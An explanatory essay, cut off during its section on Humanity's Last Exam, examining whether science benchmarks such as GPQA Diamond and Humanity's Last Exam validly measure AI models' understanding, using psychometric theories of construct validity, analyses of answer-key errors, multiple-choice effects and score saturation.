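# Do expert-knowledge benchmarks measure how well AI systems understand specialised science?

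## What a benchmark score claims and what would make the claim valid

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method. Developers run their models on it and publish the result, usually as a percentage, so that others can compare models. Many benchmarks cover specialised science. Chemists, biologists, physicists and physicians write the questions, often at graduate level or beyond. Readers commonly take a high score as evidence that a model understands the science.

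Psychologists dealt with this kind of inference long before language models existed, because nobody can directly observe what intelligence tests and personality questionnaires are meant to measure. They use the term "construct" for the ability or trait a test is meant to measure, such as anxiety or understanding of condensed matter physics. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and argument support interpreting a test score as a measure of the construct.

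### From responses to a score, and from a score to a claim

An item is one question together with its reference answer, and the reference answers make up the answer key. A grader decides whether a response matches the key. The grader may be a person, a short program that compares text, or another language model. Benchmark designers favour closed-ended questions, which have one definite answer such as a number or a letter from A to D, because they are easy to grade. Open-ended questions need a rubric, a list of criteria for giving credit. The score is the share of items that the grader marks correct, sometimes averaged over several runs, since a model may answer the same question differently each time.

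Here is an invented test question from first-year chemistry. Nitrogen and hydrogen combine into ammonia, which breaks down again into the two gases (N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃). A rigid, sealed vessel at constant temperature holds all three at equilibrium, meaning both reactions run at the same rate, so the amounts don't change. A chemist injects more nitrogen. When the mixture has settled again, does the vessel hold more ammonia than before, less, or the same amount? The answer marked correct is "more".

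If the model answers "less", that is a model error. If it answers "the ammonia yield rises" and a program searching for the word "more" rejects this, that is a grader error. If the question left out the word "rigid", that would be a benchmark error, because in a cylinder with a movable piston, adding nitrogen to some mixtures reduces the amount of ammonia. The answer "more" would then not always be correct, and a careful chemist could be marked wrong.

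Suppose a model gets 90% on 200 such items. Concluding from this score that the model understands chemistry requires several inferences, and each can be wrong even if the others are right.

1. From responses to marks. The key has to be right, the question has to have only one answer, and the grader has to recognise that answer in whatever form it comes.
2. From marks to a dependable score. With 200 independent items the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 86% to 94%. A rival model at 87% may be no worse.
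3. From these items to the field. Questions that are easy to mark may leave out whole activities, such as planning a synthesis or judging whether a spectrum is good enough to trust. Contamination, meaning a model's exposure to the test questions or answers, also makes success on these items a poor guide to success on others.
4. From right answers to understanding. The model may have reached the answers by a route that has little to do with chemistry.
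5. From understanding to use. Anyone who trusts the model with research because of its score assumes that what the test calls for is also what the research calls for.

A faulty answer key or a rigid grader usually lowers a knowledgeable model's score, while lucky guesses, lenient graders and memorised answers raise a model's score above what its knowledge justifies.

### Recall, familiarity and understanding

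The step from right answers to understanding is the hardest to check. A model might answer that adding nitrogen produces more ammonia because its training text contained that question, which is recall. It might rely on surface familiarity, matching the question's wording to the usual answer after processing hundreds of similar problems in which "add a reactant" goes with "more product". Or it might work from the relation that governs the case. At a given temperature, the ratio [NH₃]² / ([N₂][H₂]³), where the brackets stand for concentrations, always settles back to a fixed value, K. Extra nitrogen pushes the ratio below K, and the mixture can only restore it by making ammonia.

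A single response of "more" is consistent with all of these. Further questions can distinguish between them, and they let a tester define "understanding" without deciding anything about a model's inner life.

- Rewording. Ask what happens to the hydrogen (it falls), or name the gases by formula only. Recall of one particular text may break here. Familiarity often survives, which makes this the weakest of the checks.
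- Transfer to a new problem. Limestone in a hot closed vessel is in equilibrium with quicklime and carbon dioxide. Someone adds more limestone. The rule "more reactant, more product" predicts more carbon dioxide, but the pressure of the gas stays where it was, because a pure solid does not enter the ratio.
- Changed evidence. Give the measured concentrations and K, and ask which way the mixture will move. Then alter one concentration so that the ratio passes from below K to above it. A model that uses the data reverses its answer.
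- Limits. Ask whether the original answer still holds under a piston that keeps the pressure constant. Extra nitrogen now also expands the mixture and thins out the other gases. Written in amounts of gas, the ratio is proportional to n(NH₃)² n(total)² / (n(N₂) n(H₂)³), and its logarithm changes with added nitrogen at the rate 2/n(total) − 1/n(N₂). Once nitrogen makes up more than half the mixture, that rate is positive, the ratio climbs above K, and ammonia breaks down.

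Many people who passed first-year chemistry would get the piston case wrong. Understanding comes in degrees, and a chemist who cannot produce the derivation may still see that the rigid wall mattered. Passing the checks does not prove that a model understands, because the limestone and piston problems are in textbooks too. It does make recall and familiarity less likely explanations, especially when the tester has made up the variants.

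### Why a human exam's validity does not carry over

Chemistry exams sort students reasonably well partly because of who sits them, so the same exams may not work as well for a model. Messick made the general point in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that scores depend on the people responding and the setting as well as the items, so we need evidence to know whether scores keep their meaning for another group.

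Students forget most of what they read, so it is easier for them to learn how equilibria work than to memorise every problem that examiners have ever set. A student who solves the sixty problems on an exam can therefore probably solve sixty new ones. The student has usually also spent time in a laboratory, which the exam does not test but people who rely on its results take for granted. Testers cannot safely assume that a model that solves the same sixty problems has either the ability to solve new ones or the laboratory experience. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, adds a statistical version of the objection. Testers assume that the test items are independent of the test-taker, but a model's training corpus may contain the test. He concludes that established human tests can guide the design of tests for models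 but that testers cannot simply adopt them.

Human exams also skip things that examiners seldom need to check in people. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict performance with larger numbers, which language models have struggled with. Human exams also rarely ask the same question in different words, although small changes in wording can change a model's answer.

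Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, adopted a distinction about coaching from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. If coaching improves pupils' intellectual work in school as well as their marks, the test is still a valid measure of that work, but if it raises only their marks, the test is a poor one. Developers coach their models whenever they use a benchmark to choose training data or methods, which raises the same question of whether anything improved apart from the score.

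### Kinds of evidence, and three accounts of what they are evidence for

Testers use a few standard kinds of evidence to support an interpretation of a score. Content evidence shows that the items sample the whole field the score is supposed to cover. Convergent evidence shows that scores rise and fall with other measures of the same or a closely related construct. Discriminant evidence shows that scores do not correlate with things they should be independent of, such as response length. Predictive evidence shows that scores forecast a later outcome, such as success in a laboratory project. Reliability is the consistency of scores when testers repeat the measurement with new runs, other items of the same kind or other graders.

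Reliability alone is little evidence that a test is valid. A bathroom scale, for example, gives very consistent readings but doesn't measure height. Theorists agree on this, but they disagree about what has to be true for a test to be valid.

The American psychologists Cronbach and Meehl addressed cases in which there is no adequate outside measure to check a test against. An employer who picks workers with a block-handling test needs to know only that the test predicts good work, but a psychologist who says that a test measures anxiety is claiming more than that. Cronbach and Meehl proposed that a construct, such as anxiety, gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs, which together form a nomological network. The network links constructs with each other and, at some points, with things that people can observe. A test measures the construct to the extent that its scores behave as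 the network predicts. In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam, 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of their tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class or career aims. Together, these results favour anxiety over academic ambition as the explanation of the scores.

For the ammonia item, a network would link understanding of equilibrium closely to success on the limestone problem and on numerical problems with K, and only loosely to recall of boiling points. Testers would put all of these questions to many models and check whether the results fit this pattern. If the models that answer "more" do no better than the rest on the limestone problem, Cronbach and Meehl allow more than one explanation, and this result alone can't show which is right. The ammonia item may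 not measure understanding. The theory may be wrong, for instance because abilities that go together in students don't go together in models. Or the experiment may have been flawed, perhaps because the limestone question was badly worded.

On this view, validity is a matter of degree, and testers can sometimes set bounds on it. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. If a test meant to measure creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which the tester has defined as no part of creativity, then at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores reflects something other than creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, that suggests creativity accounts for between 36% and 84% of the variation. The lower bound is tentative, because the test and the task might overlap in something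 other than creativity.

Cronbach and Meehl also described how a new measure can replace the standard first used to check it, and the same could happen with answer keys. People first judged heat by touch, and they accepted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch. Its readings then proved more regular, physicists worked out a theory that explained them, and people stopped treating touch as the standard. In a science benchmark, the experts' answers are the initial standard, as touch was for heat. As long as models are far less accurate than the people who wrote the key, a mismatch almost always means a model error. That assumption becomes less safe as models improve.

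Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, treated validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a test rather than of the test itself. He defined it as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions based on test scores, including their social consequences. Validity is threatened when a test leaves out parts of what it is meant to measure, which he called construct underrepresentation, or when it also measures something else, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. The second problem can make a test too hard, as when a chemistry exam is written in difficult prose and taken by weak readers, or too easy, as when some pupils already know a reading passage. Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, later turned this view into a procedure for stating every claim an interpretation contains and then evaluating each one.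 These claims concern scoring, generalisation to similar items, extrapolation beyond the test, and the decision based on the result.

Whether the ammonia item is valid depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. A correct answer is quite good evidence that the model will give first-year students the textbook answer, as long as the key is correct and the test includes a few similar items. It is hardly any evidence that the model can advise the operators of an ammonia plant. Showing that would take far more, because a plant runs with flowing gases, a catalyst and impurities, none of which the item mentions.

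Denny Borsboom, a Dutch psychometrician, thinks both approaches lost sight of the simple question of whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. Borsboom's 2003 doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, argues the case at greater length and holds that validity is a property a test has or lacks, with no degrees in between. On this view, psychologists had been classifying validation, the work of finding out whether a test has that property.

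Borsboom argues that networks are too loose. If intelligence is whatever correlates positively with general knowledge and negatively with criminal behaviour, too many things fit the description, and psychology has no theory precise enough to narrow them to one. He also writes that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Height and weight correlate at about 0.80, but weighing people does not measure their height. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning may correlate perfectly, because both depend on the same discharge and how far away it is, but measuring one is still not measuring the other.

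On the causal account, the ammonia item measures a grasp of equilibrium only if models differ in that grasp and those differences cause differences in their answers. If some models have it, others have merely memorised the sentence, and all of them answer "more", then the item does not measure grasp among those models. A correlation between marks and understanding would not be enough to make the item valid. Larger models trained on more text may both recall more chemistry and reason better about it, so their marks could closely track understanding even if recall alone produced the answers. Borsboom limits the causal claim to differences between test-takers. Saying that differences in intelligence cause differences in IQ scores is weaker than saying that John's intelligence causes John's score. The weaker claim suits a leaderboard, which ranks models, but it gives less support to the statement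 "this model understands chemistry".

The three accounts of validity differ less in the methods they recommend than in their definitions. Cronbach and Meehl count watching people work through a test among the best informal ways to learn what their scores reflect. It may show, for example, that errors on a mathematics test come from misread questions. Messick says that direct probes of the processes behind responses are possibly the most illuminating evidence. Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to study the processes by which the attribute affects the score. A tester can probe such processes by changing the concentrations in the ammonia problem and seeing whether the answer changes with them, without first choosing among the three theories.

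### Freiesleben's case for networks

Timo Freiesleben, a philosopher at LMU Munich, argues that Cronbach and Meehl offer the best foundation for testing language models for broad abilities such as reasoning and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe).

Freiesleben objects that the causal account is too demanding. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in certain patterns. Researchers who study the internal workings of models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as facts about Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. A strict follower of Borsboom could reply that nobody should then talk about measuring such abilities in models. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because the vocabulary helps people describe and predict what models do. He also objects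 that Messick and Kane concentrate on what people infer from a score and say little about what the construct is. He notes that Kane thought inferences about theoretical constructs typically need an underlying network.

He answers the charge of looseness on practical grounds. Psychologists have thin networks because they cannot easily give the same people dozens of tests, whereas it is easy to run another test on a language model. He therefore recommends drawing up the network before writing any benchmark. Researchers would list the narrow tasks that make up an ability and its expected relations to other abilities, build and validate a benchmark for each task, and combine the results into a score for the ability. They would then check the correlations across models and, where these disagreed with the theory, revise either the benchmarks or the network. For reasoning, he starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll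 theory, a hierarchy of human cognitive abilities with strong empirical support, though he grants that it may not fit models. Some studies suggest that a model can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which would be unexpected under the theory. In such conflicts he would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is less mature than the theory.

Defenders of the causal account can reasonably reply that models from different companies learn from much the same text by similar methods, so their scores may rise together on every benchmark in a network whatever the cause, producing the expected correlations. Freiesleben accepts that coherence does not meet Borsboom's standard. He calls coherence a necessary condition if causal structures exist, and otherwise a partial justification for using psychological words about models. Followers of Messick and Kane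 can reply that defining a construct well still does not establish whether a hospital or laboratory should rely on a score. Freiesleben partly concedes this too, saying that networks would benefit from their ideas when legal and ethical consequences are considered.

His advice seems most useful for science benchmarks at the design stage. Chemistry has syllabuses and textbooks, so benchmark authors can list in some detail what a person who understands equilibrium should be able to do, and decide beforehand which results would count against their benchmark. The network is less useful for showing why a model succeeds. To show that, a tester has to change the question or the data, which is closer to what Borsboom asks for.

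### What benchmark authors do in practice

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark developers consider any of this. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then removed papers whose abstracts did not describe a new benchmark of the right kind, which left 522. After reading these, 29 expert reviewers kept 445. One reviewer completed a questionnaire for each paper on what the benchmark was for, what its tasks were, how it scored them and what the paper claimed, and another sorted the answers into standard categories. For 46 randomly chosen papers, two reviewers did the coding independently. Their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is moderate agreement, so differences of a few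 points between the percentages below mean little.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, and 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that other researchers use the same word for something else or that no clear definition exists. Convenience sampling, which means using whatever questions are readily available, was the only method in 12.3% of the benchmarks. The paper gives 27.0% in one place as a further group that partly relied on it and in another as the overall figure, so the total is either 27% or about 39%. Only 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, without which readers can't tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to chance in the selection of questions. Exact matching against an answer key was at least part of the scoring in 81.3%, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 53.4% offered some evidence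 of construct validity.

The review covers language-model benchmarks of every sort, and it leaves out those that companies released without peer review and those in specialist scientific journals. Its percentages therefore describe the habits of a research community and cannot convict any particular chemistry or physics test. From them Bean and colleagues drew eight recommendations, with a checklist for each:

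- define the phenomenon, and measure its parts separately;
- keep other demands, such as awkward answer formats, out of the score;
- sample items so that they represent the whole task;
- when reusing an older dataset, report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions;
- prepare for contamination, for instance by holding some items back;
- report uncertainty and use statistics to compare models;
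- analyse the errors, to see whether models fail for want of the ability in question or for some other reason;
- argue explicitly that the benchmark measures what its authors say it measures.

Bean and colleagues tried the list on GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems. GSM8K does well in using newly written problems, stating what they require and comparing models over repeated runs. It lacks an error analysis and held-out items, and models did markedly worse on a fresh set of similar problems, which suggests that contamination had raised their scores. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions. They are less satisfied with it as a measure of logical reasoning, because the GSM8K paper says that the problems also require reading comprehension, and nobody has separated the two.

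## GPQA: questions that specialists can answer and outsiders cannot look up

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. David Rein and colleagues, most of them at New York University, released it in November 2023. Developers soon began quoting GPQA scores when they announced new models, usually beside a score for human experts, and much of the talk about "PhD-level" models is based on that comparison.

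Rein and colleagues originally built GPQA to study how people could supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. Such experiments need questions with known answers that an intelligent person cannot find by searching the web, which is what "Google-proof" means.

### Writing and checking the questions

The designers hired people who had a PhD in one of the three sciences or were working towards one. An expert wrote a question with its options and an explanation of the answer. A second expert from the same field tried to answer the question and commented on it, and then the writer revised it. A third expert answered the revised version. The writer did not revise it again, so any fault that only the third expert noticed stayed in the question.

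Three non-experts also tried each question. They were capable people trained in another field (a physicist might get a chemistry question), and they could search the web freely. They spent over 35 minutes per question on average.

Experts earned almost $100 an hour on average, and the project cost about $120,000. Question writers earned bonuses when experts answered correctly and non-experts did not. Non-experts could earn large bonuses for correct answers, which gave them a reason to keep searching. If they had given up after five minutes, their failure would not be evidence that a question is hard to answer by searching.

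Across all 546 questions the designers collected, the expert validators chose the writer's answer 65% of the time and the non-experts 34%. Blind guessing gives 25%. The designers then cut the collection to a main set of 448 and a stricter set of 198, called Diamond, on which developers now report scores. A question entered Diamond if both expert validators had answered it correctly, or if one had and the other had made a clear mistake. In either case, at most one of the three non-experts could have answered it correctly.

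### What the gap between experts and outsiders shows

If specialists can answer a question that a clever outsider with a search engine and half an hour cannot, the question probably requires something that specialists have. Comparing the two groups rules out questions that need only general cleverness or a quick search. But the gap between them doesn't show whether a question requires understanding or recall, because a chemist may work the answer out or may remember it from a graduate course that an outsider would not know to look for.

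The expert half of the comparison also has a problem, because the same expert answers both show how hard a question is for specialists and provide the main evidence that the answer key is right. When an expert disagrees with the key, either the expert or the key may be wrong.

Suppose for simplicity that experts never match a wrong answer key. Their score is then the share of sound questions multiplied by their accuracy on those questions. A score of 65% could mean that every question is sound and experts get 65% right, or that 26% of the questions are faulty and experts get 88% of the rest right.

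To narrow this down, the designers read all of the expert validators' responses. In a quarter of the cases where a validator had disagreed with the writer, the validator acknowledged or described their own mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises 65% to about 74% (65 + 0.25 × 35) and leaves up to 26% of the collected questions in doubt. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) wrongly describes the 74% as expert accuracy after discounting flawed questions; the designers discounted the experts' own mistakes.

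Diamond should have a smaller share of faulty questions than the whole collection, since a faulty question normally had to get past two experts. The size of the reduction depends on how often experts choose the same wrong answer as the key. Assuming that 26% of the whole collection is faulty and that the two validators answer independently, about 3% of the questions on which both agree with the writer are faulty if an expert matches a wrong key one time in four, as a guesser would. If experts match it half the time, perhaps because they share the writer's misconception, the figure is about 15%. The designers suspect that experts rarely match a wrong key, but they haven't measured how often it happens.

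Testing questions on non-experts does not help catch wrong answer keys. Non-experts are at least as likely to be marked wrong when the key is wrong as when the science is hard, so requiring most of them to fail will, if anything, keep faulty questions in.

A faulty question can survive review and still have an answer that a good physicist will reliably pick. One physics question, on quantum computing, gave quantum states a property that only operations on states can have. The first validator got it wrong, blamed a careless mistake and liked the question a lot. The second validator pointed out the bad wording, but too late for a revision. The question also contained a second technical error. Yet a physicist who later wrote to the designers could still tell which option they intended from the mathematical conditions that a correct answer has to meet.

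### Why beating an expert baseline is not "above PhD level"

An expert baseline is the score of human specialists on a test, which developers report for comparison with a model's score. The best-known one for GPQA dates from September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced that the company had recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions and that its new model, o1, had beaten them. The experts scored just under 70%, according to a news report that Human Progress reposted. o1 averaged 77.3% on single attempts.

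o1's average combines uneven scores of 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. Its lead over the experts came from physics, and its chemistry score was below their overall score. OpenAI cautioned that the result showed only that o1 was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve, not that it was more capable than a PhD in all respects.

Sources disagree on what score counts as "expert level". Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, an independent tester's page of current scores, gives the experts' accuracy on Diamond as 65%, although that figure comes from the full collection. *FrontierScience* (2026), which introduces a newer set of science questions, uses 70%. LabIndex, a directory of benchmarks, lists 81.3% for the expert validators on the Diamond questions. A model that scored 75% would be above expert level by the first two figures but below it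 by the third.

The validators' 81.3% on Diamond is also partly a product of selection, because questions were chosen based on how well the validators had done on them. OpenAI's experts, whose answers weren't used to choose the questions, scored about 11 points lower on the same set. Some of that difference may come from who they were or how hard they tried, but a drop is expected when new people take a test filtered by other people's successes. Selection also lowers the non-experts' score. Diamond includes only questions that at most one of three non-experts answered correctly, so their average cannot exceed 33%.

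Human scores also depend on test conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, asks developers to state at least how much time the human participants had and what resources they could use. It warns that people without enough time, tools or incentive may produce an artificially low baseline. GPQA's designers expected an expert validation to take about 15 minutes, less than half the time non-experts actually spent. A PhD in biology also doesn't make someone an expert in all of biology, and even experts in the same subfield know different things. A geneticist who misses a question on membrane transport may never have worked on that subject.

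Some other benchmarks use a stronger human baseline. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well models choose AI research experiments, recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks and paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Using the best attempt would by itself raise GPQA's expert baseline substantially. If two experts each answer 65% of the questions correctly and their errors are independent, at least one of them is right on 88% of the questions (1 − 0.35²). Real errors overlap, particularly on faulty questions, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 65%.

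A model that beats the GPQA baseline has outperformed a typical specialist on short questions in or near that person's field, answered in a limited time. It has done so across three sciences, which hardly any human could. That is impressive, but answering these questions is different from doing the job of someone with a PhD.

### What four options add to the score

GPQA's four-option format makes grading easy, but it lets test-takers earn marks without knowing the answer. If someone knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, their expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score s corresponds to k = (s − 0.25)/0.75. By this formula, the non-experts' score of 34% corresponds to knowing 12% of the answers, and the experts' 65% to knowing 53%.

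Answer options can raise scores by more than blind guessing would. A person who never knows the answer but can always rule out two of the four options will score 50% on average. The options can also reveal mistakes. If a model mistakenly calculates the equilibrium concentration of ammonia as 0.36 when the options are 0.12, 0.24, 0.48 and 0.96, it has evidence that something went wrong, which a chemist at the bench would not have.

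Sometimes the options give away the answer even without the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option from the options alone. It scored 39% on held-out questions from MMLU, a broad academic test that draws on human exams, compared with 25% for chance. On MMLU-Pro, whose makers used a language model to write extra wrong options for a total of ten, it scored 41%, compared with 10% for chance. The extra options lowered the score expected from random guessing but helped a model that had learned what right answers tend to look like.

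GPQA's designers took explicit measures against such shortcuts. SuperGPQA, a later expansion made with the help of language models, seems to have lost some of that protection. The small model scored 34% on it without seeing the questions, where chance would give 10%. The options therefore contain clues, but a model that also sees the question may not rely on them.

Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching instead. The model being tested writes an answer to the question without seeing the options. A second model then decides whether that answer means the same thing as the reference answer in the context of the question. This is much easier than judging an answer without a reference answer, because the second model doesn't have to solve the problem.

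They first tried the method on MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check exactly. They measured how well each way of scoring agreed with the program on individual questions, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Answer matching by a very small model reached 0.97. Ordinary multiple choice reached 0.26, mostly because it gave credit for problems that the model being tested could not solve on its own.

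In a third method, the model saw each option separately and judged whether it was correct. Overall accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but agreement was only 0.43. Two methods can therefore produce almost the same score while counting different questions as correct.

Testing GPQA without its answer options required human judges, since no program can check the answers. Many of the questions also make no sense without options, such as those that ask which of the following is least likely. Two annotators identified 126 of the 198 Diamond questions as specific enough to stand alone and having a single correct answer. Removing the options from these questions lowered accuracy by over 20% across models, and the best model then scored 60%. The models' ranking also changed, with Llama 4 Scout and WizardLM 2 dropping sharply and several GPT models climbing.

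Chandak and colleagues also noticed that models write longer responses when they can see the options. The models typically solve the problem first, and if their result is not on the list, they try again or test the options one by one. That probably accounts for part of the drop. Another part may be an artefact, because the annotators were not specialists in every field and graded by comparing responses with the reference answer. If a question has a second right answer that they missed, answer matching will reject it. The drop is too large and too general for this to explain much of it, but 60% is best treated as an estimate of the models' true level.

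The 17 models in that comparison date from mid-2025 or earlier. The 2026 scores below come from the four-option format, so they do not show how far the newer models' scores would fall without the options.

### Scores near the ceiling

*FrontierScience* notes that GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first on GPQA Diamond with 96.3%, and the best model from another developer was Gemini 3.8 Flash with 95.3%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, another independent leaderboard, had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on September 1, 2026, with 95.45%. Vals AI has since archived the page and stopped testing new models on it because it considers the benchmark saturated, meaning that the leading models score so close to the attainable maximum that the test no longer separates them.

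If some answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score below 100%. Estimates of the share of faulty questions in Diamond vary, and none is based on a published expert review of all 198 questions.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong keys in the answers of 114 models. Item response theory is a branch of test statistics that relates a test-taker's ability to the chance of success on each question. In the version they used, the probability that a model of ability θ matches the key is

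P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, c is the floor for very weak models and d is the level that very strong models approach. On a sound question d should be near 1. For each question, Land and Bikel fitted the curve once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and compared the fits. If d = 0 fits better, stronger models are moving away from the key, which suggests that the key is wrong.

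Across seven benchmarks, a language model that combined the verdicts of several strong models judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong keys. The method flagged 6 of the 165 Diamond questions analysed. Land and Bikel did not have those six adjudicated, because that would take specialists, so some may be questions on which strong models share a misconception. The method can also miss a wrong key if strong models have come to reproduce it.

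Other estimates are higher. According to LabIndex, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that about 8% of Diamond questions may be invalid. Daily News' *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken* describes an audit of GPQA and two other benchmarks, which found that up to 12% of questions were broken and that top models scored around 98% on the cleaned versions. The article deserves little weight because it gives no separate figure for Diamond and doesn't name the auditor.

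If 3% of Diamond's questions are faulty (6 of 198), a model that answers every sound question correctly and never matches a wrong answer key would score 97%, just above GPT-6 Astra's 96.3%. If 8% are faulty, the same model would score only 92%. To reach 96.3%, it would have to match the wrong keys 54% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. If 12% are faulty, it would have to match them 69% of the time.

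So either Diamond has fewer faults than the higher estimates suggest, or models are good at giving the marked answer to bad questions. The second is quite possible, because some faults leave the intended answer obvious, as in the quantum-computing question. Writers' mistakes can also be predictable, and a model that anticipates common misconceptions will gain marks. GPQA's answers are also available online, so a model may have seen them. Higher scores above the ceiling still show that something has improved, but not necessarily the model's grasp of science.

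Rankings at the top of the table mean very little. The first 15 models on the Vals AI list are within 2.8 percentage points of each other, or five to six questions, and the standard error of a 95% score on 198 questions is about 1.5 points. The two leaderboards' scores for Gemini 3.8 Flash differ by almost a point. A score can also reflect more than one model. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that can pass flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of tasks across the full set of evaluations, mostly on scientific questions such as GPQA's.

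Diamond is still informative below the top scores. The Vals AI list runs from 27% to 95%, and the gap between a model at 60% and one at 90% is far too large for faulty answer keys or chance to explain. Diamond is also useful for checking whether a small or cheap model has kept the abilities of a large one. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for instance, scores a point higher than Claude Fable 5.1 at less than a tenth of the price per token. A very high score also makes some explanations of later failures unlikely. If a model at 95% gives poor advice on a synthesis, the reason is probably not a general lack of graduate-level chemistry.

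The questions that top models still miss may now be the most useful part of the benchmark. The highest-scoring models each miss only about seven to ten, few enough for specialists to check by hand whether the model or the answer key is wrong.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) presents GPQA as representative of a benchmark design that no longer works, in which questions are text-only, easy to grade, and answerable by human experts in a few hours. The article suggests giving up at least one of these features. Designers could add images, set much longer tasks, or accept work that only people can judge. They could also pose problems that no human has solved but whose solutions a program can check, so no expert has to supply the answer.

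## Humanity's Last Exam: how selecting for difficulty also selects for errors

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 questions in mathematics, the natural sciences, engineering and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, released it in early 2025. They wanted a harder test because leading models were already scoring above 90% on MMLU. They kept only questions that current models answered wrongly, a method called adversarial filtering.

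Selecting for difficulty guarantees low scores at first, but it also favours questions with wrong answer keys. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, so the question looks hard.

### Collecting and reviewing the questions

Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Each submission needed a question, either a short answer or a list of at least five options, and a written solution. The answer had to be unambiguous and hard to look up. Many questions require graduate-level expertise, but the organisers also accepted trivia, historical details and local customs.

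Before any human reviewed a question, the organisers tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's consortium of contributors (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. They also tested questions without images on o1-mini and o1-preview. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

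Reviewers with graduate degrees then read the questions in their own fields. In the first round, each question had one to three reviews, mainly to help the writer improve it. In the second, organisers and expert reviewers chose from the better-rated questions. About 6,000 became candidates, and 2,500 made up the public exam. The organisers also kept a private set to check whether models had become better at the public questions than at unpublished ones.

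According to the preprint of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers did not have to verify an answer in full if doing so would take more than five minutes. They could instead judge whether the question followed the guidelines. Five minutes is very little time to check the answer to a question that every leading model has just answered incorrectly.

HLE's review, unlike GPQA's, did not have other experts answer each question, so for most questions only the writer had to work out the answer. GPQA cost about $220 per collected question, including the writing. At that rate, 2,500 questions would have cost about $550,000, slightly more than HLE's prize pool.

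After the release, the organisers offered rewards for reports of errors. They also tested models with and without web search to find questions whose answers were too easy to look up. If a model got a question right only with search, they inspected the question by hand and removed it if the answer was easy to find. This step also tends to leave faulty questions in. When the answer key is wrong, a model that finds the correct answer online is marked wrong, so the question isn't flagged for inspection.

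### Why the filter concentrates errors

Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which (5%) have wrong answer keys, and models solve 90% of the other 950. The filter removes the 855 they solve and keeps 95. If models never match a wrong key, the filter also keeps all 50 faulty questions. The share of faulty questions then rises from 5% to about 34% (50 of 145) before any human review.

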